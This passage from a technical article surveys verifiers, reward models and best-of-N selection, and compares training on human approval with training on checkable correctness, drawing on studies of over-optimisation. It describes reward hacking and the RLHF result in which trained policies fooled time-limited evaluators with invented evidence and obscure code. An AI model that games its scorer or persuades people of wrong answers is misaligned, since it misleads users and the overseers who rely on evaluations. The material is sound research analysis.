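| 100 | 63% | 99.8% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 15.4% |

With 100 samples, the system nearly always returns an answer, but about 85% of those answers are wrong. Someone who looked only at coverage would expect four times its actual success rate.

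A developer improving this verifier would gain more from reducing false positives than false negatives. If it accepted every right answer instead of 90% of them, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it accepted 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the share would rise to 65%. The system can make up for a rejected right answer by sampling again, but more sampling also produces more wrong answers that the verifier might accept. With no false positives, as with a proof checker and a correct formal statement, 100 samples would give a 60% chance of returning a right answer.

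False positives matter most on hard problems because many more of the sampled answers are wrong, so the verifier has more chances to accept one. An average error rate on easy or mixed problems can make a verifier look much safer than it is on hard problems, where developers most want extra samples.

### When another attempt costs more than it gains

Results with real tests roughly match this arithmetic. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval's original tests to accept or reject programs, then checked the accepted ones against the much larger extended set. A larger share of the accepted programs were wrong for weaker models. In many cases, a weak model's accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so generating more programs could not raise the weak model to GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

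Iyengar's results on the same benchmark seem to show the opposite. The tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Both results can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if 90% of GPT-4o's programs and 10% of Vicuna's were right, and right programs always passed, about 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be right, compared with 88% of Vicuna's.

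A wrong answer can also do more harm than no answer, for instance if someone deploys a program with a subtle bug. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a cost of between 0 and 8, with nothing gained or lost when no program passed. If a wrong answer costs $c$, returning an accepted answer pays only when its chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

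which is 50% for a cost of 1 and 80% for a cost of 4. The verifier above would clear the lower bar on the easier problem (67%) but not the higher one, and on the harder problem (15%) it would clear neither.

In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the researchers ignored the cost of computing time. It was zero for some weak models when the penalty for accepting a wrong program was high. The system stops at the first program that passes, so only the harder problems are left after several failures, and a program that passes on these is more likely to be wrong. Wrong programs that passed were also less readable than correct ones and followed style instructions less closely.

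The reason for stopping early should apply to other work. The exact numbers of attempts won't, since the benchmark consists of short programs with human-written tests and the models date from 2024.

### Over-optimising the score

Many systems return the top-scoring answer, however low its score. Their accuracy depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are right, and the scorer may be more or less reliable on those answers than it is on average. As more answers are sampled, the top score keeps rising, but accuracy can start to fall, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier beyond 400 samples.

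Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human votes would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models to predict the labels. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of N answers and scored the picks with the large model.

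The large model's grades first rose with N and then fell, following the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the system's output from what the model would ordinarily write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The researchers chose this curve using N up to 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models learned almost nothing.

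Since $d$ grows very slowly, a system can sample far too many answers before the damage becomes obvious. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which are invented values. The grade is 0.83 at N = 10 and peaks at 1.00 near N = 150. At N = 60,000, which takes about 400 times as much computing as the peak, the grade has fallen to 0.66, still above the 0 that the curve assigns to a single unselected answer.

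Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, on average, but a higher score still predicts a better answer. For quality to fall as the score rises, the errors must be unusually large or must depend on the answers, as they do when a scorer rewards jargon.

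The study's "gold" grades came from a model of human approval, so the experiment did not measure correctness. It shows that selecting answers with an imitation of a judge can eventually lower the judge's own ratings of those answers. A developer who uses approval in place of correctness must also account for the judge's mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues' results provide no simple rule for how much selection a given amount of preference data can support.

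PPE tests selection against real correctness labels. Frick and colleagues had each reward model choose among 1 to 32 answers and plotted how often the chosen answer was right. On the programming problems, many of the curves turned downward as the number of answers grew. The table shows results for answers by Claude 3 Haiku, averaged over all five subjects.

| Scorer | Highest accuracy at any number of samples | Accuracy with 32 samples |
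|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 63.3% | 60.5% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 58.6% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 56.5% | 48.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 56.5% | 46.2% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 46.7% | 35.5% |

The researchers identified each curve's peak after seeing the results, and a peak can't be lower than the curve's end, so gaps of 2 or 3 points between them may be noise. The losses of 8 to 11 points are too large to dismiss this way, and they occur within 32 samples, which many developers would consider a modest number.

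Some of these falls may have a simpler cause than over-optimisation. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, scored the wrong program higher in most of PPE's code pairs. A scorer that is wrong more often than right will tend to do harm even at N = 2, and no choice of N will help. A developer can tell the two causes apart by plotting accuracy from N = 1. If accuracy rises before it falls, a smaller N is a reasonable remedy, but if it falls from the start, the developer needs a different scorer.

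### Counting answers

Majority voting needs no scorer or labels, and tidy headings can't influence it because it uses only the final answers. It works when the model's most common answer to a problem is right, even if most samples are wrong. If 30% of samples give 6 cookies per person as the final answer and no other number reaches 25%, majority voting picks 6.

If the most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote less likely to be right, just as adding labelers does when each is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose 40% of samples give the correct answer, 6, and 60% give 3 because the model usually misses the words "two dozen". A majority vote over 101 samples is right only about 2% of the time, even though coverage exceeds 92% with five samples.

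In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that the accuracy of voting on a benchmark must therefore level off at the share of problems whose most common answer is right. They calculated this limit using 256 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, so voting was still well worth doing. The model was right in more than half its attempts on only 20% of the problems. Most of the vote's other successes came from problems where the wrong answers were scattered.

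With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, choosing the most common answer solved 87% of problems, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, was 100%. Voting failed on the remaining problems because the model repeated the same mistake across its attempts. Voting also requires software that can tell when two answers match, so it can't be used for essays and is awkward for programs.

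### Combining weak scorers

Averaging the scores from several mediocre scorers gives a bad scorer as much weight as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a method that weights scorers by their estimated accuracy. Weaver needs correctness labels for only about 1% of the questions, often five to ten.

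Weaver turns each score into a vote for or against an answer, discards the least useful scorers, and estimates the accuracy of the others from how often they agree. Suppose half the answers are right and three scorers judge them with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, making their mistakes independently. The 90% and 80% scorers will agree on 74% of answers, the 90% and 60% scorers on 58%, and the 80% and 60% scorers on 56%. If every scorer does better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits those three figures, so Weaver can calculate the accuracies from the rates of agreement. It uses its few labels to estimate how many answers are right overall.

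Each vote then gets a weight equal to the logarithm of the scorer's odds of being right, here 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4. If the best scorer accepts an answer and the other two reject it, a simple majority rejects it, but the weighted vote accepts it because 2.2 is more than 1.4 + 0.4.

Weaver chose among answers by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using reward models and LLM judges of similar size or smaller, and picked the right one 87.7% of the time on average across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. That beat majority voting by 13.5% and plain averaging by 17.1%, and roughly matched OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained specifically for reasoning. Running dozens of scorers on every answer takes a lot of computing, so Weaver's developers also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. This smaller model kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification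 by up to 99.97%.

Majority voting assumes that judges make independent mistakes. When they share an error, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a correct answer. Iyengar examined eight LLM judges from Weaver's published data and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

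Weaver's combined score also worked better on math than on science. For answers by Llama 3.1 70B, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when using the judges. On GPQA it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call. More scorers are worth adding only if they catch different mistakes, and a developer has to test that on each kind of problem.

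### Giving the selector more to go on

Selection has sometimes worked better since 2024. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano make eight attempts at fixing each bug in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs, and at least one of the eight was right for 79.0%. Their selector used models as critics to reject flawed fixes, then compared the rest in pairs. It reached 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

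These conditions are easier than those in *Large Language Monkeys*, because the model usually solves the task on the first attempt and there are only eight candidates, so correct answers are usually not rare. Still, the result shows that a selector can recover most of the gain from sampling without the hidden tests.

Showing the selector more of the surrounding code improved its choices among the same candidate fixes from another model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its advantage over chance in comparing a right fix with a wrong one rose from 4 to 9 percentage points, and it recovered 40% of the possible gain instead of 24%. Repeating a comparison can strengthen a small advantage like this one, provided the repetitions don't all produce the same mistake. Extra candidates didn't help when the selector had no real advantage, and a selector that favoured wrong answers made the result worse.

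Training a scorer on correctness for one narrow task can also help a great deal. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a small model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer and to assign that reasoning a higher probability when the answer was right. The task was Countdown, which requires combining four given numbers to reach a target. Selecting answers by this probability gave a correct answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. A few lines of code can check a Countdown answer perfectly, so the result is mainly a sign that the method might be worth trying where no such check exists.

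### Measuring errors before setting the number of samples

The right number of samples and the right strictness for the verifier depend on each other. When a system makes only one attempt, a right answer that the verifier rejects is lost. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, an LLM scored each proposed fix. With one attempt, returning every fix solved 32.5% of the tasks, while returning only those that scored above 0.5 solved 25.1%. With more attempts, another right fix may be available, so the verifier can be stricter. The best policy used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

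Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a pilot to choose a combination of models, samples and verifier calls. The developer samples perhaps 8 to 64 answers to each of a set of typical problems, labels them as right or wrong, and records the verifier's verdicts. SPLIT uses these data to estimate how the model's success rate and the verifier's errors vary from problem to problem, then predicts the result of each combination within the budget. On problems outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

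In the pilot, mixing samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B added 1.6 points on MATH. It would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent, but the two models mostly fail on the same problems.

When a verifier only accepts or rejects answers, sampling can stop at the first accepted one, because later accepted answers are no more likely to be right. In tests on programming problems, stopping there was as accurate as drawing all the planned samples and used 5% to 25% less computing. Accuracy rose by about half a point when the saved computing went to problems that still had no accepted answer.

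All of these experiments reused published samples, and a pilot is less reliable when its labels are wrong or its problems differ from the real work. Its results also go out of date when the model changes. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers by Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers by the 8B version. Setting a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, removed the difference. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust, so a developer who moves to a stronger model may have to write better tests.

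## Training a model on predicted approval

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas best-of-N only chooses among answers the model already writes. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer and a scorer rates it. A second network, the value model, estimates the score the policy would get on average. Training makes the answer's wording more likely if its score is above that estimate and less likely if it is below. Over thousands of answers, the policy comes to write more of whatever raised its score.

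How a policy can raise its score depends on the scorer and on what the policy can change. The invented preference model from earlier gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.8 for each unit of polish. Raising the share of right answers from 50% to 60% therefore adds 0.1 points on average, while adding half a unit of polish at the same accuracy adds 0.4. A policy that can do both probably will, but one that can't find the right answer can only learn polish. The same happens if the scorer can't recognise the right answer, because correctness then adds nothing to the score.

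### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues trained policies on stand-ins for human approval and then asked people to judge the results. In the reading task, the policy answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, a second policy wrote Python solutions to problems that came with 34 tests on average. The reading policy started from Llama 2 and the programming policy from DeepSeek-Coder, both with 7 billion parameters.

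The team used two reward models for reading. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the general one on 38,716 votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so it used the two-test stand-in described earlier.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading answers, and ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. Reading evaluators had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while programming evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

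| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount, as would happen if correctness had stayed exactly the same and all the extra approval had gone to wrong programs.

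The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from training having removed the obvious mistakes. The evaluators hadn't become careless either. They spent the full three minutes on answers to reading questions in both cases, and slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540). Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained policy's output.

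The evaluators' comments suggest how the answers misled them. Before training, the reading policy often gave irrelevant evidence for a wrong answer, or argued for one option and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

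In the programming result, the reward was a very weak verifier rather than a learned preference model, and the policy learned to satisfy it without solving the problem. The result is still relevant here because the evaluators checked programs in much the same way, with a few simple tests, so programs that passed the verifier also tended to pass the evaluators' checks.

As a control, the team trained policies on correctness, rewarding only right choices or programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, and evaluators accepted far fewer extra wrong answers than under the other rewards. This is the best evidence that the choice of reward caused the problem, because reinforcement learning on the same tasks with a better reward didn't have the same effect. But because the reward covered only the choice of answer, the reading policy's explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators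 frequently marked themselves as unsure.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's activations. A similar detector had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on the trained programming policy.

### Stories that the scorer never saw

The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the experiment's code that during training the policy received only the opening of each story, roughly a tenth of an average passage. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and found that 88.6% of the training examples did not.

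The reward models received even less information: the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. They could score how plausible an argument sounded, but had no text to check its quotations against. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the score rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original paper. But the trained policies chose one letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

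The researchers then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model with room for longer inputs, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Access to the story accounts for most of the gain, since accuracy stayed close to chance when they removed the full stories but kept the other changes.

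The repaired experiment does not show that training on approval is safe once the scorer has the evidence. Its new prompt instructs the reward model to decide whether the policy's answer is correct, and explains that special tags mark which quotations match the story word for word. This makes the scorer somewhat more like a verifier. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong.

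Chandna and colleagues also published a reply from Wen's team, which says the missing information was part of the design. The team argues that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that many smaller developers have to cut their inputs. The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because the evaluators in the study had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model was given none of it. Wen's paper also presented its training setup as standard practice, and Chandna and colleagues point out that it never mentions the shortened stories.

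The original control complicates the criticism slightly. Accuracy improved when the reward was correctness, presumably with the same shortened stories, so the policy could learn to be more accurate. The other runs lacked a scorer that could reward that improvement.

I would therefore be too strong to say that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people on the basis of the reading results.

They are better evidence about a narrower situation, in which the scorer has no access to the facts that decide the question. This is fairly common. For example, a preference model that scores a reply about a museum's opening hours usually can't look up the hours.

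The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, which include the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

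### The same training with either reward

Comparisons of RLHF and RLVR usually change both the prompts and the reward, because RLHF runs use chat requests and RLVR runs use mathematics problems. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests.

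Runs on the first two sources could use a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference. Runs on any of the three could use a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which never saw a reference answer. Every run used PPO with the same settings and sampled about 61,000 answers. None had a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which normally limits over-optimisation.

The table shows the main results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. Software can check the answers to the first four tests, two in mathematics and two in programming. The last two measure win rates against older GPT-4 models, as judged by another language model.

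| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 44.1% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 61.1% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 57.6% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 62.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
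| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 56.1% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 56.4% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Replacing the verifier with the reward model made little difference in mathematics. Even the policy trained on chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, came within a point of the verifier-trained policy on MATH500. That policy did far better on the open-ended tests than any policy trained with a verifier.

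The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 81.0% on MATH500 after chat training and 82.4% after mathematics training with a verifier. Neither reward helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much with mathematics. Its MATH500 score started at 43.6% and ended between 42.6% and 47.8%.

Two results in the table favour the verifier, but neither is conclusive. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the verifier-trained mathematics policy led the chat-trained one by 2.6 points. However, two runs of another configuration with different random seeds differed by 1.5 points. The chat-trained policy was also ahead with the 8-billion-parameter model, 15.7% to 13.5%. On MBPP, the reward-model runs were about 4 to 6 points behind the verifier runs, but the gap shrank with the larger model.

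The programming scores are a less reliable measure of ability than they appear. The mathematics policy trained with a verifier fell from 58.5% to 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through the prompts, then reached 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues attribute the early swings mostly to how quickly each run learns the response format. Formatting matters less in mathematics. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to between 19.6% and 21.6% in the four runs they analysed.

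Most of the improvement in mathematics probably came from ability that the model already had. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the untrained model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once, compared with 36.7% for the chat-trained policy and 38.9% for the mathematics policy trained with a verifier. These gaps are smaller, at least in relative terms, than those for a single attempt. A scorer only has to favour careful working on average to make a model produce its better answers more often, but teaching the model to solve problems it can't yet solve may require a more accurate scorer.

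The open-ended results measure predicted approval, since the judge in both tests is a language model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower win rates but ranked the three policies it compared in a similar order. The advantage also remained after an adjustment for length and formatting. But a higher win rate does not show that the answers are more accurate. Yin and colleagues did not check the facts in the chat answers, and no human evaluators judged whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

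### What the reward model had learned

The result would be most striking if the reward model had learned only from votes for the more appealing answer. Yin and colleagues describe its training data as human preferences, but they don't say how the labelers judged the answers. The title of the paper that introduced the Skywork-Reward-V2 models mentions people and AI systems curating the data together. If that process included checking answers, some labels record correctness as well as approval.

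In tests, these reward models can often recognise right answers. A model from the same family scored highest in the recent comparison described earlier, which included PPE's correctness test. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may encode some aspects of correctness.

The experiment therefore suggests only that a good modern reward model can replace an answer key during a short training run on problems of this kind. It doesn't show that approval can replace correctness, because the reward model may have learned to predict both. A clearer test would be to train two reward models from the same base, one on quick votes and one on checked answers, and repeat the experiment with each.

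### Why developers turned to verifiers

Two influential projects chose verifiers for tasks with checkable answers, though neither published a full comparison with rewards from preference models. The Tülu 3 team first trained its models on preferences and then used RLVR on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following. In one experiment, the team changed only the reward, adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward on GSM8K. The verifier alone gave better GSM8K results, and adding the reward model made average performance across other tests noisier.

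This shows that one reward model's scores did not help once a verifier was available, but not how that reward model would have done alone on the same problems. The team had trained it on a public preference dataset and used its scores in addition to the verifier, so a better reward model or a different weighting might have changed the result.

Compute requirements also influenced the team's choices. Training with PPO on a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, took about four hours on one machine and gave slightly better average results. The team therefore used direct preference optimisation for preferences and kept PPO mainly for verifiable rewards. It still used a reward model to initialise the value model, because this gave the best results.

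The gains from RLVR were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while its average over all tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%. Verifiable rewards did not prevent over-optimisation. When the team weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, average scores tended to fall.

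*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a more direct reason. The team trained an early version, R1-Zero, with rules that checked final answers and formatting. For reasoning tasks, it avoided learned reward models, both those that score whole answers and those that score individual steps. It had observed that both kinds are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", meaning that the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

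That account draws on experience from a much larger training effort than Yin and colleagues' experiment, but the passage gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how quickly the problem appeared or how good the reward models were. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek still added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last stage of R1's training, while rules continued to score reasoning. It argues that this was feasible only because earlier stages had established the model's reasoning.

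The objection to learned scorers may apply less to those trained on correctness. Aggarwal and colleagues used verifiable rewards to train a language model to reason about answers before judging them, then trained policies on its comparisons. These policies did better than those trained with conventional reward models or rule-based verifiers on mathematics, physics and instruction following. Rules handle complicated mathematical expressions poorly, so a learned judge has an advantage there.

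### Why the studies disagree

The results most likely differ because the scorers had access to different information. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to check an answer, so a capable reward model can detect a faulty step. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the deciding evidence was in a story that the reward model never received. The policy learned nothing useful without the story but improved by 23 points when the story was restored, although the new prompt and model may have contributed.

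The policies also differed in what they could learn. Yin and colleagues started with a model that already solved most MATH500 problems, so the scorer had many good answers to reward. Wen and colleagues' reading policy started at about 52% on two-option questions, barely better than guessing, and usually had too little of the story to do better. It could therefore raise its score more easily by learning to argue well than by learning to answer correctly.

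The quality of the reward models probably mattered too. One was trained on fewer than 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes, while the other came from a family that leads several recent benchmarks. Because the studies also used different tasks and policies, it is unclear how much of the difference reward model quality explains.

A short training run, though, may stop before the damage appears, since Gao and colleagues found that true quality can rise for a while before it falls. Yin and colleagues' data contain a possible early sign of this damage. Between the tenth and fifteenth passes through the chat prompts, the policy's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 45.1% to 61.2%, while its MBPP score fell from 61.1% to 56.4%. One of the verifier-trained policies also lost 2.5 points on MBPP over the same period, so the drop may be noise or a side effect of long training on few prompts. But the two scores diverged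 in the way we would expect at larger scale if DeepSeek's warning is right.

Part of the disagreement may also come from measuring different things. Wen and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers, while Yin and colleagues counted how often answers were right. Both can rise together, since a policy could solve more problems than before and also give more convincing arguments for its remaining wrong answers. Neither MATH500 nor a win rate would reveal the second change. Showing timed evaluators the wrong answers from each of Yin and colleagues' policies would test for it directly.

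## Training a model on an imperfect verifier

Verifiers and preference models can both misjudge correctness, but they differ in more than how often they do so. A developer therefore needs to compare more than their error rates when choosing which one to train on.

Training experiments from 2026 suggest that a verifier's error rate isn't enough to predict how training will go. Some policies learned almost normally from a verifier that reversed its verdicts 30% of the time. Others stopped solving problems altogether because of an error that affected few answers at the start. The outcome depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

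### How random errors weaken the signal

Many teams run RLVR with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

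Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that it accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, FPR, and rejects every right answer with the same probability, FNR. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. Subtracting the group's average leaves the gap between them unchanged:

$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a J of 0. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. The table applies the formula to the error rates given earlier for three verifiers from Gupta and Joshi's survey. The first two checked answers to MATH-500.

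| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| LLM verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The LLM verifier gives the policy about half the signal of a perfect one. AceMath-7B-RM has a similar J but errs in the opposite direction, rejecting many right answers and accepting few wrong ones. The comparison is rough because AceMath-7B-RM's rates come from different data with artificially corrupted answers. Still, J clearly doesn't distinguish a lenient verifier from a strict one.

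Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for a whole training run. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are wrong. In their simplified model of GRPO, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. With any positive J, the policy should eventually reach the accuracy it would have reached with a perfect verifier. At a J of 0.5, it needs roughly twice as many steps.

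The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and reversing some of the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

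The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. At a J of 0.3, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives, which may be partly due to the division by $\sigma$. Early on, when most answers are wrong, a verifier whose only errors are rejecting right answers gives few rewards, so $\sigma$ is small and each reward counts for more. Near the end of training, the same division favours a verifier that never rejects a right answer, so a longer run might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

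None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one, so the experiment doesn't confirm that they eventually would. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, and the gap in accuracy persisted even when the researchers greatly increased compute by sampling more answers per problem. The prediction also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, training settles at a point that depends on J, so a noisy verifier lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

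### A dispute over how much noise is tolerable

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. With a set probability, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems, mainly by the share of tests it passed. The score was 0.890 after training on correct results. It stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% noise, fell by 2.0 points at 30% noise, where J is only 0.4, and dropped substantially at 40% noise and above. The true losses could be larger, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

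A policy learns unusually easily under noise that flips every reward in a group, because the flip exactly reverses every advantage. If the noise flips 30% of groups, the other 70% push the policy in the right direction and the flipped ones push it in the opposite direction, which leaves 40% of the signal on average.

Errors on individual answers can change the ranking within a group. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong. Reversing all eight verdicts gives every answer a reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. Reversing only one verdict gives that wrong answer a large advantage over the other seven. With 10% noise (J = 0.8 in both cases), the best score was 0.891 when errors hit whole groups and 0.864 when they hit individual answers, compared with 0.900 for correct tests.

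The same paper reports a much worse result with a real judge. The team replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. By the end of training, the smaller judge's policy had fallen to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, but the smaller one also accepted more incorrect work. Each result comes from a single run, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim to know which errors harmed the policy. They also say that their design can't show whether precision matters more than recall, although Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to prioritise precision.

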